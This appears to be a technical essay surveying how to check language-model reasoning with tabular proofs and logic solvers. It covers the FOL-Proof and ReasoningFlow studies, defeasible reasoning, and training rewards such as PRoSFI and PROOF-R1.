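Translation accuracy can fall quickly as sentences get longer. In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) had three small models, with at most about 7 billion parameters, translate sentences from three existing datasets and from LongFaithCheck, a new one in which each item has seven to ten predicates. The models got 66% to 74% right on the existing datasets but only 23% on LongFaithCheck. About 43% of the LongFaithCheck formulas were malformed, and 60% of the well-formed ones were wrong. The malformed formulas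 are less dangerous because any program can reject them. Stronger models would surely do better.

### Catching mistranslations

FOL-Proof is a program that checks translations from English into logic. It uses a hand-built grammar of English to work out the possible readings of a sentence, and turns each reading into a formula by fixed rules. For example, "Every student saw a teacher" has one reading in which all the students saw the same teacher and another in which they may have seen different ones. The solver Z3 then tests whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of these formulas. If one is equivalent, FOL-Proof certifies the model's formula. If FOL-Proof has searched all the readings it can handle and none match, it rejects the model's formula. Otherwise it abstains.

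Clark and Katz compared this with several ways of using language models as checkers. They took correct formulas and made one change to each, such as reversing an "if ... then" or adding a "not". The table shows the share of correct formulas each method accepted and the share of altered ones it rejected.

| Method | ProofWriter: correct accepted | ProofWriter: altered rejected | LongFaithCheck: correct accepted | LongFaithCheck: altered rejected |
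|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOL-Proof | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 80.1% | 97.8% | 98.8% | 49.9% |
| Majority of three small models | 99.4% | 61.1% | 99.9% | 26.8% |
| Formula to English and back to a formula | 90.3% | 22.0% | 0.9% | 98.8% |
| Back-translation compared clause by clause | 53.0% | 86.3% | 59.1% | 68.4% |

FOL-Proof's perfect score for accepting correct ProofWriter formulas comes from a test that used only formulas it had already certified. On the full set of correct ProofWriter formulas, it certified 78% and abstained on the rest. It also covers only a limited part of English and needs a set of conventions for each new domain.

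Back-translation means turning the formula back into English to see whether the meaning has survived. The version in the fourth row is flawed because it turns that English into a second formula and compares the two formulas, without checking either against the original sentence. If the formula for the benefits rule is backwards and the model describes it accurately, the second formula will be backwards too, and the check will pass.

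Comparing the back-translation with the original sentence makes more sense. "Everyone who qualifies is under 21 and lives with a parent" is visibly different from the document's rule. But a model may turn a wrong formula into a plausible English sentence, restoring the missing meaning without correcting the formula. An ordinary program avoids this problem because it translates by fixed rules. Brunello and colleagues point out that turning formulas into readable English is fairly easy with a simple grammar, though someone still has to compare the two sentences.

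Asking a model to rate the translation may not help much. Zhong and colleagues had a model rate VeryTrace's translations from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.72 when the checker's verdict on the trace was right and 7.55 when it was wrong.

Another approach is to get several translations and use a solver to check whether they are equivalent. If one model translates the benefits rule correctly and another reverses it, the solver can produce a case on which they disagree, such as one where Dana qualifies but doesn't live with a parent. A person can then decide whether the rule allows this, which is easier than reading formulas. CLOVER, a system that Clark and Katz describe in their survey of earlier work, does something similar but has a language model decide instead of a person.

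Comparing several translations catches occasional mistakes, but not those that all the translators share, and translations can also differ because the sentence is ambiguous. There is some evidence that models are good at choosing between formulas, though this only works if one of the candidates is right. When Brunello and colleagues showed o3-mini the correct formula among up to eight slightly altered ones, it chose correctly almost every time on the logic-course exercises and 95% of the time on FOLIO. When it wrote the formula itself, it was correct 94% of the time on the exercises and 80% of the time on FOLIO.

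Even a certified formula may not express what the writer meant. For sentences like "some parcel is not late", FOL-Proof certified some formulas that mean "no parcel is late". The grammar allows that reading, but few English speakers would intend it.

Requiring certificates also leaves many questions unanswered. Clark and Katz let a reasoning program answer a question only if FOL-Proof had certified the question and all its premises. Every answer was right, but the program answered only 25.5% of the questions in ProofWriter. On two similar sets of artificial puzzles, it answered 56.7% (PrOntoQA) and 70.2% (RuleTaker). When it used the first formula that compiled, without a certificate, it answered 76.5% of all ProofWriter questions correctly, but about one in seven of its answers was wrong.

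## Which parts of free-form reasoning do not fit the format?

Only sentences that make claims can be translated into logic, and much of a reasoning trace makes none. Models write phrases like "let me double-check" and "this is confusing", which have no formula or assumption set.

*ReasoningFlow* describes the contents of traces in the most detail. It covers 1,260 traces, one from each of five models on each of 252 questions. The questions are 30 AIME competition problems, 198 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA, and 24 debatable statements, such as "We should prohibit flag burning", on which the model has to take a side. Three of the models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B) are reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, and the other two (Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3) are not.

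### What a trace contains

The researchers cut each trace into steps and give each step one of eight labels. A step is usually a sentence, but they split a sentence like "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" because its halves serve different purposes. The examples below come from their annotation guide, and the last column is my reading of where such a step would go.

| Label | Example | Place in a tabular proof |
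|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | "So, there are no real solutions to the inequality." | A derived line, if the step is a deduction |
| Fact | "2^10 is 1024." | An assumption on its own line |
| Assumption | "If it were 4, ..." | A temporary assumption |
| Restatement | "The temperature is 25°C" | A given premise, or a citation of an existing line |
| Conclusion | "Final answer is 5." | The last line |
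| Planning | "Let me calculate the numerator:" | None |
| Reflection | "I'm clearly making a mistake here." | None |
| Example | "Take n=1:" | Usually none |

Reasoning is the most common label, while assumptions make up 2.8% of the steps and examples 1.1%. But "reasoning" includes guesses and generalisations as well as deductions, so we can't work out from the labels what share of a trace is deductive. In one example, a model notices that 7² is 49, which is 4 × 12 + 1, and infers that all perfect squares seem to have the form 4n or 4n + 1. This is true, but no list of examples proves it. A tabular proof would drop the examples and argue from the fact that every whole number is even or odd.

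The researchers also drew fourteen kinds of links between steps. A link can mean that one step follows from another, carries out a plan, starts a check, or contradicts an earlier step. Steps had only 1.3 to 2.0 incoming links on average, across models and tasks. This suits the column of cited lines, since most rules in a tabular proof also cite one or two lines. However, the count includes links to plans and doubts, and it leaves out any premise the model never wrote down.

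To check how far the labels can be trusted, four of the researchers labeled 31 traces by hand, two people to each trace. Their agreement was 0.89 for the labels and 0.92 for the links, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They all used one person's division of the traces into steps, which removed a source of disagreement.

Gemini models then labeled the full collection. Against the human annotations, the best models had F1 scores (maximum 1) of 0.865 for labels but only 0.646 for links. When a person corrected the machine's work on 30 traces instead of starting afresh, the scores were 0.909 and 0.869, but these may be inflated because people tend to leave a plausible label alone. The links, which correspond to citations, are therefore the less reliable part of the data.

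### Where the errors go

Another model judged whether each reasoning step was correct, and the researchers traced each error forward to see whether it reached the final answer. For the three reasoning models, 79.6% of the errors never connected to the final answer, 14.4% led to a wrong answer, and 6.0% fed into a correct one.

These figures seem to be plain averages over the three models and two sets of questions (AIME and GPQA). If we pool all 8,134 errors instead, the shares are about 83%, 6% and 11%. The models that don't explore at length look quite different, as the GPQA results show:

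| Model | Errors | Not connected to the answer | Fed a right answer | Led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2,928 | 86.4% | 5.3% | 8.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 3,398 | 82.8% | 6.0% | 11.2% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1,409 | 75.2% | 7.7% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 438 | 39.0% | 23.3% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 405 | 28.9% | 11.6% | 59.5% |

The researchers inspected 30 of the unconnected errors by hand. In 12, the model had switched to another strategy, and in 10 it had corrected the mistake. In three, the error depended on an assumption that the model later rejected, and in two it was an irrelevant fact. The other three only looked unconnected because the annotation had missed a link. So perhaps one in ten of the "harmless" errors matters, though 30 cases is a small sample. The judge was also too strict at times. Of the 153 errors it reported, people agreed clearly with 94, partly with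 29, and not at all with 30.

Wrong intermediate steps can lead to a right answer by luck. In an example from Ling and colleagues, GPT-3.5 has to compare the chance of rolling more than 3 on a die with the chance of rolling two even numbers in a row. The correct chances are 1/2 and 1/4, a difference of 1/4. The model calculated 1/3 and 1/12, which also differ by 1/4.

### Should one bad line sink the whole trace?

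Ling and colleagues' filter discards a solution if any step fails, which is reasonable for a short solution where nearly every step supports the answer. But QwQ's GPQA traces contained an average of 17 reported errors each, and DeepSeek-R1's contained 15. A checker that was good at finding errors and rejected every trace with an error would reject most of these traces, including many whose final argument was fine.

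People who train models to score reasoning steps face the same choice. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels beginnings of traces instead of single steps, so once a trace contains an error, every continuation counts as erroneous. This is simple and consistent, but it gives the same label to a step that builds on the mistake and a step that fixes it. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, argue that correct and incorrect steps often alternate in long traces. They had a language model distinguish "error propagation", where later steps build on a mistake, from "error cessation", where the model stops building on it. They then trained a scoring model on 1.7 million samples labeled this way.

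The citations in a tabular proof show which lines the conclusion depends on. A checker can follow them back from the last line, test only the lines it reaches, and report the rest as unused. If a model writes a bad line 7, notices, and writes a correct line 8, line 7 does not affect the result as long as no later line cites it. The checker still correctly rejects a proof that reaches a right answer through an error.

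In a tabular proof, a model can't get a bad line past the checker by relying on it without citing it, because the step that needs the line would fail. This could happen in a free-form trace, where a language model has to infer the links between lines and can miss one.

Corrections in the middle of a trace seem to help. In *ReasoningFlow*, when a model explicitly corrected an earlier step, the original step was right 64% of the time and the replacement 84% of the time. The replacement supported a correct final answer 20% of the time, compared with 5% for the original.

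But reasoning can also lead a model into error. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, asked a model questions about the technical documents that define internet protocols. In one setting, they planted three false statements in each question, and the model resisted them in only 92 of 863 cases. Sometimes it detected a false statement but still made up further "facts" to fit the question.

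On ordinary questions, traces with false claims averaged 9.3 explicit reflections, compared with 4.4 in correct traces, and contained about twice as many words like "perhaps". Lu and colleagues think that reflection reinforced the errors. I'm not sure the counts show this, since a hard question could cause both the doubts and the errors, and the flawed traces were also longer. The counts do show that frequent reflection isn't necessarily a sign of careful reasoning.

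### Assumptions that nobody closes

The "assumption" label, partly inspired by natural deduction, is the closest thing in these traces to a temporary assumption. The researchers define an "assumption" as a premise that the model marks as not necessarily true and that later steps depend on.

A later step refuted an assumption in 161 cases, as in a proof by contradiction. In another 2,514, one assumption led to the next, as when a model tries one option and then another. Together these patterns cover 41.9% of the assumptions.

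The other 58.1% should not all be counted as left open, because some are uncertain facts, such as "assuming the C-H stretching wavenumber in methane is around 3000". This assumption is not meant to be discharged, since the model has no better figure and the answer depends on it. In a tabular proof, that line's number would stay on the left down to the last line, where a reader could see it.

Nobody seems to have counted how often models leave a temporary assumption open by mistake. The count would be hard to get from the data, because none of the fourteen kinds of link marks the discharge of an assumption. When a trace moves from "suppose n is even" to "now suppose n is odd", a link joins the two assumptions, but nothing marks where the first one stops applying. The rule for reasoning by cases also requires a line saying that n is either even or odd, which may be missing from the trace.

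Even models that try to write formal proofs can leave out required lines. Arkoudas and Batzoglou describe a proof by the model deepseek-reasoner meant to derive q from "p₁ or p₂" by cases. One case ended in a contradiction instead of q. A sympathetic reader accepts this because a contradiction entails q, but the rule requires q at the end of both cases, so a checker rejects the step until somebody adds a line deriving q from the contradiction.

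Steps under a false supposition are often false themselves, so a step-by-step judge may mark them as mistakes. The researchers warn that evaluators should treat these deliberate errors differently from ordinary ones. A tabular proof does this automatically, as with the contradiction on line 5 of the running example.

### Pennies

The remaining obstacles concern meaning, and they affect steps that are plainly part of the argument.

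Ling and colleagues report a problem in which Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, then gets 27 pennies from her father and 19 from her mother. The expected answer for how many pennies she has now is 17 + 27 + 19 = 63. ChatGPT instead converted the quarters into 250 pennies and started from 267, which led to 313. Their judge couldn't detect the error.

"Pennies" can mean coins or an amount of money. The two meanings are easy to confuse because the difference matters only for the quarters. It doesn't matter for the parents' gifts, since 27 penny coins are worth 27 cents.

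To write the argument as a table, someone has to choose what the symbols mean. If a symbol stands for the number of penny coins, then 267 doesn't follow from 17 pennies and 10 quarters, and the checker rejects the step. If it stands for money in cents, every step passes and the answer is 313. The checker can't determine which reading is right. Both are defensible, unlike the mistranslations described in the previous section, and only the purpose of the question favours one of them.

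A table at least prevents a writer from switching meanings partway through a proof. If coins and money, for example, have separate symbols, any step from one to the other needs a premise that connects them. A list of what each symbol means also lets the reader dispute specific definitions.

### November has 30 days

Some reasoning steps use common knowledge that the question doesn't state. If Marin eats 4 apples a day, calculating that he eats 120 in November requires knowing that November has 30 days. Ling and colleagues let a step use such knowledge without listing it, and rely on the judge to catch a false version, such as that November has 29 days.

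A tabular proof requires the fact to have its own line, but it is unclear which other facts need one. Presumably Marin eats whole apples, is alive all month, and doesn't fall ill. The prompt that Zhong and colleagues use to extract a problem's background asks for every assumption, explicit or implicit. Its examples include "All apples are whole apples (no fractions)" and "Time progresses linearly". A model can't follow this request literally, because the list of implicit assumptions is endless.

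We can stop adding premises once a solver finds that they entail the answer, so we don't need to list assumptions such as the linear progress of time. However, this test doesn't determine how basic the premises should be. The line "Marin eats 120 apples in November" also entails the answer, but it is useless as a justification. The solver doesn't help with exceptions either. "Marin eats 4 apples every day in November" is enough for the proof, but it is true only if he never fell ill, so we still have to consider illness when judging whether the premise is true, even though we don't list it separately.

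AI researchers met this difficulty decades ago. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, John McCarthy noticed that we draw conclusions from what a puzzle leaves out. If the puzzle is about crossing a river by canoe, we assume there is no bridge. He and Patrick Hayes also identified the "qualification problem". To predict that an action will succeed, we check a few essential conditions and presume nothing else interferes, because listing every possible interference would be cumbersome and some haven't occurred to anyone yet.

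A practical response is to stop listing assumptions at some point and say so. *Audit-of-Understanding* (2025) describes a method where a model lists the assumptions an answer needs and marks each one as supported or missing. The model must then answer from the supported assumptions alone, and give a conditional answer if an important one is missing. The left-hand column of a tabular proof does something similar. The paper proves that if the marking is perfect, the resulting reasoning uses no unsupported premise, but a model can't mark an assumption it hasn't listed.

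### Steps that are only likely

Most of what people infer in daily life is likely rather than certain. For example, we believe a wall is grey because it looks grey. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* uses perception as an example of reasoning that clearly justifies its conclusions without being deductively valid. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible because further information can defeat it.

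The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) gives standard examples. If Tweety is a bird, we infer that Tweety flies, but we retract this when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. If the streets are wet, we infer that it has rained, but we retract this when we learn that the streets were due for cleaning today and the roofs are dry. In both cases, we drop a conclusion because a premise was added, even though none was withdrawn.

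Adding a premise to a tabular proof can never invalidate a conclusion, because deductive entailment is *monotonic*: if Γ ⊢ X, then Γ, Y ⊢ X, where Γ is any list of premises and Y is any further premise. Adding Y can rule out some of the cases in which all of Γ is true, but it can't create new ones, so X is still true in all the cases that remain.

A new premise appears in the table as a new line marked A. It changes no existing line, and the checker still accepts every line it accepted before.

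In the running example, the tracking page doesn't show the parcel, so we conclude that the shop hasn't sent it. If we then learn that the tracking site has been down since this morning, we should drop that conclusion. But if we add "the site is down" as line 7, line 6 still passes, with "the shop hasn't sent the parcel" resting on lines 1 and 2.

If a neighbour saw the courier collect the parcel and we add "the shop has sent the parcel" as a premise, the premises contradict each other. Anything then follows from them, including that the shop owes the customer a thousand pounds. So the format provides no way to retract a conclusion when new evidence contradicts it.

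Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeaters, and the parcel example contains one of each. The neighbour's report is a *rebutting* defeater because it is a reason to believe the opposite of the conclusion. The news about the site is an *undercutting* defeater because it is a reason to doubt that the blank page supports the conclusion, though it doesn't suggest that the shop sent the parcel.

The trouble comes from line 1. When we said that the page shows the parcel if the shop has sent it, we meant that it normally does. We can make this explicit by letting n stand for "tracking is working normally" and assuming n on its own line:

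| Assumption set | Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1) | (p ∧ n) → q | A |
| 2 | (2) | ¬q | A |
| 3 | (3) | n | A |
| 4 | (4) | p | A |
| 3, 4 | (5) | p ∧ n | ∧I: 4, 3 |
| 1, 3, 4 | (6) | q | MPP: 1, 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | (7) | q ∧ ¬q | ∧I: 6, 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | (8) | ¬p | RAA: 4, 7 |

The conclusion now also rests on line 3. When we hear that the site is down, we withdraw line 3, and line 8 loses its support. The logic is still monotonic, but the person using the table can change their mind without rewriting line 1. De Kleer's extra assumptions for doubtful inferences work much the same way.

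This doesn't tell us when we may assume n. Logicians have developed rules for that. In Raymond Reiter's default logic, for example, a default rule lets us draw a conclusion as long as it is consistent with everything else we know. A program could apply such a rule, but it would have to check the step against everything known, because the cited lines can't show that there is no evidence to the contrary. Any later addition could also overturn the result.

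The rules can also conflict. Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican, and Quakers are usually pacifists while Republicans usually aren't. A "skeptical" reasoner draws no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist, while a "credulous" one may accept either answer. In Tweety's case, the more specific rule naturally wins because penguins are a kind of bird, but Quakers aren't a kind of Republican, or Republicans a kind of Quaker. A checker for default reasoning would need a policy for such conflicts, and logicians haven't agreed on one.

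The format does not fit steps that are only probable, and writing "probably" in front of a formula doesn't solve this. If two statements are each 80% likely, the rule ∧I would join them, but the chance that both are true can be as low as 60%, and lower still as a proof joins more statements. A table can safely contain statements *about* probabilities, such as that a fair die has a 1/2 chance of landing above 3, because the arithmetic that follows is certain.

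These limits of the format matter more in medicine and law, where many steps are uncertain, than in competition mathematics, where few are once the reader has understood the question. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out in 1949 that a judge can find that no contract exists even when the standard definition of a contract is satisfied, because some exceptional circumstance defeats the claim.

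### A messy trace as a table

This invented question combines these problems. Sam's library book was due on Friday. Sam took it back at the weekend. The library fines anyone who returns a book late. Does Sam owe a fine?

The table below lists each sentence of a short trace in the style of a reasoning model, the label it would probably get, and what happens to it in the proof.

| Sentence | Label | In the proof |
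|---|---|---|
| The book was due on Friday and went back at the weekend. | Restatement | Partly line 1 |
| I need to see whether that's late. | Planning | Dropped |
| Say it was Saturday. | Assumption | Line 5 |
| Then it was a day late. | Reasoning | Line 6, with help from line 2 |
| Wait, is the library even open on Saturdays? Maybe closed days don't count. | Reflection | Dropped |
| A book returned on Monday would be three days late. | Example | Dropped |
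| If it was Sunday, that's late too. | Assumption, then reasoning | Lines 7 and 8, with help from line 3 |
| So Sam probably owes a fine. | Conclusion | Line 10, without "probably" |

In the proof, s means that Sam returned the book on Saturday, u that he returned it on Sunday, l that it was late, and f that he owes a fine.

| Assumption set | Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1) | s ∨ u | A |
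| 2 | (2) | s → l | A |
| 3 | (3) | u → l | A |
| 4 | (4) | l → f | A |
| 5 | (5) | s | A |
| 2, 5 | (6) | l | MPP: 2, 5 |
| 7 | (7) | u | A |
| 3, 7 | (8) | l | MPP: 3, 7 |
| 1, 2, 3 | (9) | l | ∨E: 1, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | (10) | f | MPP: 4, 9 |

All ten lines follow the rules, but I had to do more than copy.

I added lines 2 and 3, which aren't in the question. A checker that allows only the given premises would reject the proof at the end until somebody approved those lines. I also added line 9, because the trace doesn't include the conclusion that the book was late whichever day it was. The model went straight from the second case to the fine, and a reader fills in the missing step without noticing.

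I took "the weekend" to mean Saturday or Sunday, although some people would include Friday evening, and I assumed it was the weekend after the due date. If Sam returned the book the weekend before, lines 2 and 3 are false and he owes nothing. The same assumption is implicit in the trace.

The most questionable change was dropping the doubt about closed days, which I treated as a passing thought. I also dropped the word "probably", which may have been there because of that doubt. The proof now shows that Sam owes a fine if lines 1 to 4 are true, and line 4 allows no exceptions. A more careful version would replace line 4 with "if the book was late and no exemption applies, Sam owes a fine" and assume on a separate line that no exemption applies. The conclusion would then depend on that assumption, and the left-hand column would record the model's doubt. The checker accepts both versions, so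 it can't determine which one is faithful to the trace.

### Does the exploration need to be in the table?

A model could avoid many of these problems by exploring in ordinary language, at any length, and then writing a table containing only the final argument, just as mathematicians publish proofs without their discarded drafts. Plans, doubts, examples and abandoned attempts would never need a formula.

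I think this reply is right about those parts of a trace. The error figures support it, since most of the reasoning models' mistakes lay outside the final argument. Further support comes from *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), in which Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues turned traces about grid puzzles into graphs of claims. They separated the claims that supported the solution from those that checked it afterwards. As traces got longer, checking grew relative to the solution. Traces with a larger share of claims supporting the solution also tended to have fewer false claims.

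It matters who writes the table. Berdoz and colleagues used language models to extract the claims and the rule behind each one, with a placeholder wherever a premise was missing. They checked 200 of these rule applications by hand and found 75.5% fully correct, counting a single missing premise as an error. At that rate, if errors were independent, a ten-step argument would be extracted correctly only about 6% of the time. A stronger model would probably do better than GPT-5-mini, the small model they used for the rules, but it still seems safer to have the model that solved the problem write the table itself.

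Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that some models used the proof itself as a scratchpad while they worked out how to reach the conclusion. A checker that skips unused lines can tolerate this, provided that the model doesn't cite its failed attempts.

A table that leaves out the exploration also leaves out the model's doubts, which can help a reader judge which steps are correct. In *ReasoningFlow*, reasoning models' steps on AIME and GPQA were correct 78.1% of the time when the model commented on them favourably, 66.2% when it sounded unsure, and 45.6% when it was negative.

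The reply also doesn't resolve ambiguous wording. "Pennies" and "weekend" are just as ambiguous in a polished argument as in a rough one. The final argument about the parcel still depends on the tracking working normally, and if the model settled that question while exploring and left it out of the table, the reader won't know there was a question.

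## Can models be trained to reason in checkable lines?

Reinforcement learning can train a model to write lines that a program can check. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program gives each one a score, called the reward. Training then makes solutions that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

Most training of this kind rewards only right answers, so a model can be rewarded for reaching them through bad steps. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, checked models' reasoning with formal tools, which disproved 39.3% of the steps in solutions with right answers and 52.4% in solutions with wrong answers. Some of these steps may have been fine, since automatic translation into logic can introduce errors.

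### PRoSFI: a reward for solutions in which every line follows

*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) introduces PRoSFI, a training method that rewards the steps as well as the answer. The model first reasons in English, then writes its steps as a tabular proof without the assumption column. Each step has an identifier, its dependencies (the premises or earlier steps it uses), a conclusion in logical notation, and the name of a rule.

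In one of their examples, the model has to decide whether it is true that Hattie does not gain community respect. Three of the premises matter:

- h1: If Hattie stands up for her principles, she gains community respect.
- h3: Hattie has moral courage.
- h4: Everyone who has moral courage stands up for their principles.

After training, the model wrote two steps, shown here with shortened formulas:

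| Line | Formula | Cited lines | Rule the model named |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | standsUp(hattie) | h3, h4 | Universal instantiation and modus ponens |
| Answer "false" | ¬¬respected(hattie) | h1, s1 | Modus ponens |

A strict proof checker would reject both lines. The first applies two rules at once, and the second needs another rule to get from "respected" to "not not respected". PRoSFI accepts them because it uses a solver or an automatic prover to test whether the cited lines entail the new one, and ignores the rule names.

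The reward depends on the answer and on whether every step passes:

| Solution | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, and every step passes | 1.0 |
| Right answer, but at least one step fails | 0.3 |
| Wrong answer in the correct format | 0.1 |
| Anything else | 0.0 |

PRoSFI differs most clearly from an answer-only reward on a problem that the model already gets right every time. With an answer-only reward, all eight solutions score 1.0, so none beats the average and the problem provides no training signal. If two of the eight pass every PRoSFI check, those two score 1.0 and the other six score 0.3, for an average of 0.475. Training subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives +1.73 for the two good solutions and −0.58 for the rest. The model can therefore keep improving its reasoning steps even when all its answers are already correct.

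The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, and 769 training problems from ProverQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles told as short stories. The researchers removed problems whose answer is "uncertain", so guessing would be right half the time. They tested the model on 64 hard problems and 128 new, even harder ones, with 16 attempts at each.

| Training | Hard: right answer | Hard: right answer and valid reasoning | Harder: right answer | Harder: right answer and valid reasoning |
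|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 9.0% | – | – |
| Reward for answers | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Reward for full Lean proofs | 92.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% | 10.5% |
| PRoSFI | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

The paper's "soundness" measure requires both a right answer and valid reasoning. On the hard problems, about a quarter of the right answers came with valid reasoning under the answer-only reward, compared with about four-fifths under PRoSFI.

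Many of the invalid steps look harmless in prose. For example, two solutions drew conclusions that the premises did not support. One went from "Miracle is community-oriented" to "Miracle is not self-centered", and took that to mean "Miracle is selfless". The other noted that Alvaro was facing adversity and was either staying motivated or pursuing his goals, and concluded that he had overcome the challenge.

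A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the solutions as valid or invalid. Chen and colleagues checked ten of its verdicts for the answer-only model and ten for PRoSFI. They agreed with all ten for the answer-only model but found those for PRoSFI slightly too strict, because the judge had failed two solutions over an unnecessary premise and a misnamed rule. This suggests that the judge wasn't biased towards PRoSFI. However, five of the ten PRoSFI solutions contained a truly invalid deduction, which is more than expected from the table, though ten is a small sample.

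It is also unclear whether the answer-only model received formulas. The paper's main text describes a prompt with formulas, but its sample prompt contains only English. If the sample is accurate, part of PRoSFI's advantage could come from having the formulas. They probably don't explain most of the advantage, because the Lean version apparently shared PRoSFI's set-up and did far worse.

In the Lean version, the model had to write full formal proofs that could be checked by Lean, a proof assistant. Only 13.8% of its solutions to the hard problems, and 4.4% of those to the harder ones, earned the full reward. The proofs that passed were often a single call to an automatic simplifier and had little to do with the model's English reasoning. A model of this size can apparently state what each step concludes but not prove it formally.

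Checkable lines are also useful after training. When the researchers sampled several solutions to a problem and chose one in which every line passed, the share of chosen solutions judged valid rose with the number of samples. Sampling more from the answer-only model didn't help, because the program couldn't check its prose.

### PROOF-R1: a score for every line

PRoSFI gives a right answer the same score, 0.3, whether its reasoning has one bad step or ten. In PROOF-R1, the September 2026 training system discussed earlier, Zhang and colleagues score each step separately.

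The program goes through the steps in order and records the conclusions it accepts. A step may cite only the given premises and conclusions already recorded. In one problem, Jayceon has no raw talent, and he either has raw talent or is dedicated, but not both. If he is dedicated, he either achieves success or stays humble, but not both. He achieves success.

Before training, the model concluded that Jayceon was not dedicated. The program rejected this because the premises imply the opposite. The model then used the rejected conclusion to argue that Jayceon stays humble, and the program rejected that step too, because the conclusion it cited wasn't on the record. After training, the model correctly concluded that he is dedicated and therefore doesn't stay humble.

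Each ordinary step gets one of four scores:

| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| Badly formed | 0.0 |
| Well formed, but doesn't follow from the accepted lines it cites | 0.1 |
| Follows, but doesn't fit the named rule or adds nothing new | 0.3 |
| Passes every check | 1.0 |

Some rules are harder to apply than others, so the training adjusts each step's score by subtracting the recent average score of steps that named the same rule. It keeps this average between 0.3 and 0.7, so a step that follows logically but names the wrong rule never gets a positive adjusted score, and a step that passes every check always gets at least +0.3.

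A correct answer adds credit only to the steps that can be traced back through the last line's citations. If a model proves an irrelevant fact and then guesses the answer correctly, the answer adds no credit to that step.

The next table compares models before and after this training. All of them trained on ProverQA, including those tested on other datasets.

| Model and test problems | Right answers | Steps that follow | Steps that also fit their rule |
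|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ProverQA | 46.3% → 54.0% | 50.1% → 54.7% | 9.2% → 23.0% |
| GLM-Z1 9B, ProverQA | 71.8% → 89.3% | 82.6% → 95.0% | 52.5% → 87.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, ProofWriter | 80.9% → 94.9% | 77.1% → 97.6% | 51.8% → 85.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, FOLIO | 88.9% → 90.9% | 64.5% → 82.6% | 38.9% → 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FOLIO | 49.7% → 62.8% | 69.0% → 69.3% | 15.0% → 28.5% |

These are shares of steps, so the share of proofs that pass in full is lower.

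The FOLIO results are the most informative because people wrote the problems and none were used in training. The problems also require seven kinds of rules about "all" and "some" that the training didn't cover, which the researchers listed in the prompt and added to the checker. After training, the share of steps that passed the checker rose from 34.9% to 63.1% for steps that named a new rule, and from 39.7% to 58.9% for steps that named an old one. So the model seems to have learned to apply a listed rule exactly, not just to imitate the rules it had practised.

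But the test used only 51 problems with three attempts each, and Qwen3-8B went from 136 right answers to 139. About two in five of its steps still failed the rule check.

Removing the step scores hurt performance most. On hard ProverQA problems, 90.2% of Qwen3-8B's steps passed the rule check with the full system, compared with 57.7% without the step scores and 85.7% when credit for a right answer was no longer restricted to the steps used to derive it.

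Zhang and colleagues also compared the directions in which the step scores and the answer credit push the weights of the 7-billion-parameter model. The two directions were about 97 degrees apart in the early layers and about 127 degrees apart in the last layer. Above 90 degrees, an update for one tends to undo some progress on the other. The combined update still improved both, but rewarding answers evidently doesn't automatically improve the steps.

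It is harder to say how much PROOF-R1 improves on PRoSFI. PRoSFI's code wasn't available, so Zhang and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper. With Qwen3-8B, 94.4% of PROOF-R1's steps on ProverQA passed the rule check, versus 89.3% for the best alternative they tried. On the hard problems, the 7-billion-parameter model got 44.9% of answers right with PROOF-R1 and at most 40.0% with any alternative. The PRoSFI paper, however, reports 93.0% for the same model and the same source of problems. Zhang and colleagues kept the "uncertain" problems and trained with smaller batches, but it isn't clear that these differences explain such a large gap.

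### Neither system lets the model suppose anything

A PRoSFI step must follow from the premises and earlier steps it cites. If a model wrote "suppose Hattie doesn't stand up for her principles" as a step, the step would fail because no earlier line would entail it.

PROOF-R1 has an explicit list of rules that let the model use *modus ponens* and *modus tollens*, join or split an "and", rule out one side of an "or", build or use an exclusive "or", and apply a general statement to one individual. A final rule ties the last line to an answer option. Neither this list nor the rules added for FOLIO include conditional proof, reductio or reasoning by cases.

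Many arguments don't need these. The running example about the parcel reduces to a single step of *modus tollens*. The argument about Sam's library book uses "Saturday or Sunday" and a conditional for each day to conclude that the book was late. A solver accepts this in one step, so PRoSFI would pass it. PROOF-R1's list has no rule for it, so the step would presumably score 0.3, and the training would discourage a correct inference.

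A solver can hide a whole argument by cases inside one line. Chen and colleagues also trained PRoSFI on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one of them, Oliver remarks that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. A person would probably reason as follows:

1. Suppose Oliver is a knight. Then his remark is true, and Zoey is a knave.
2. Suppose he is a knave. Then his remark is false, so exactly one of its two halves is true. "Oliver is a knight" is the false one, so Zoey is a knave.
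3. Either way, Zoey is a knave.

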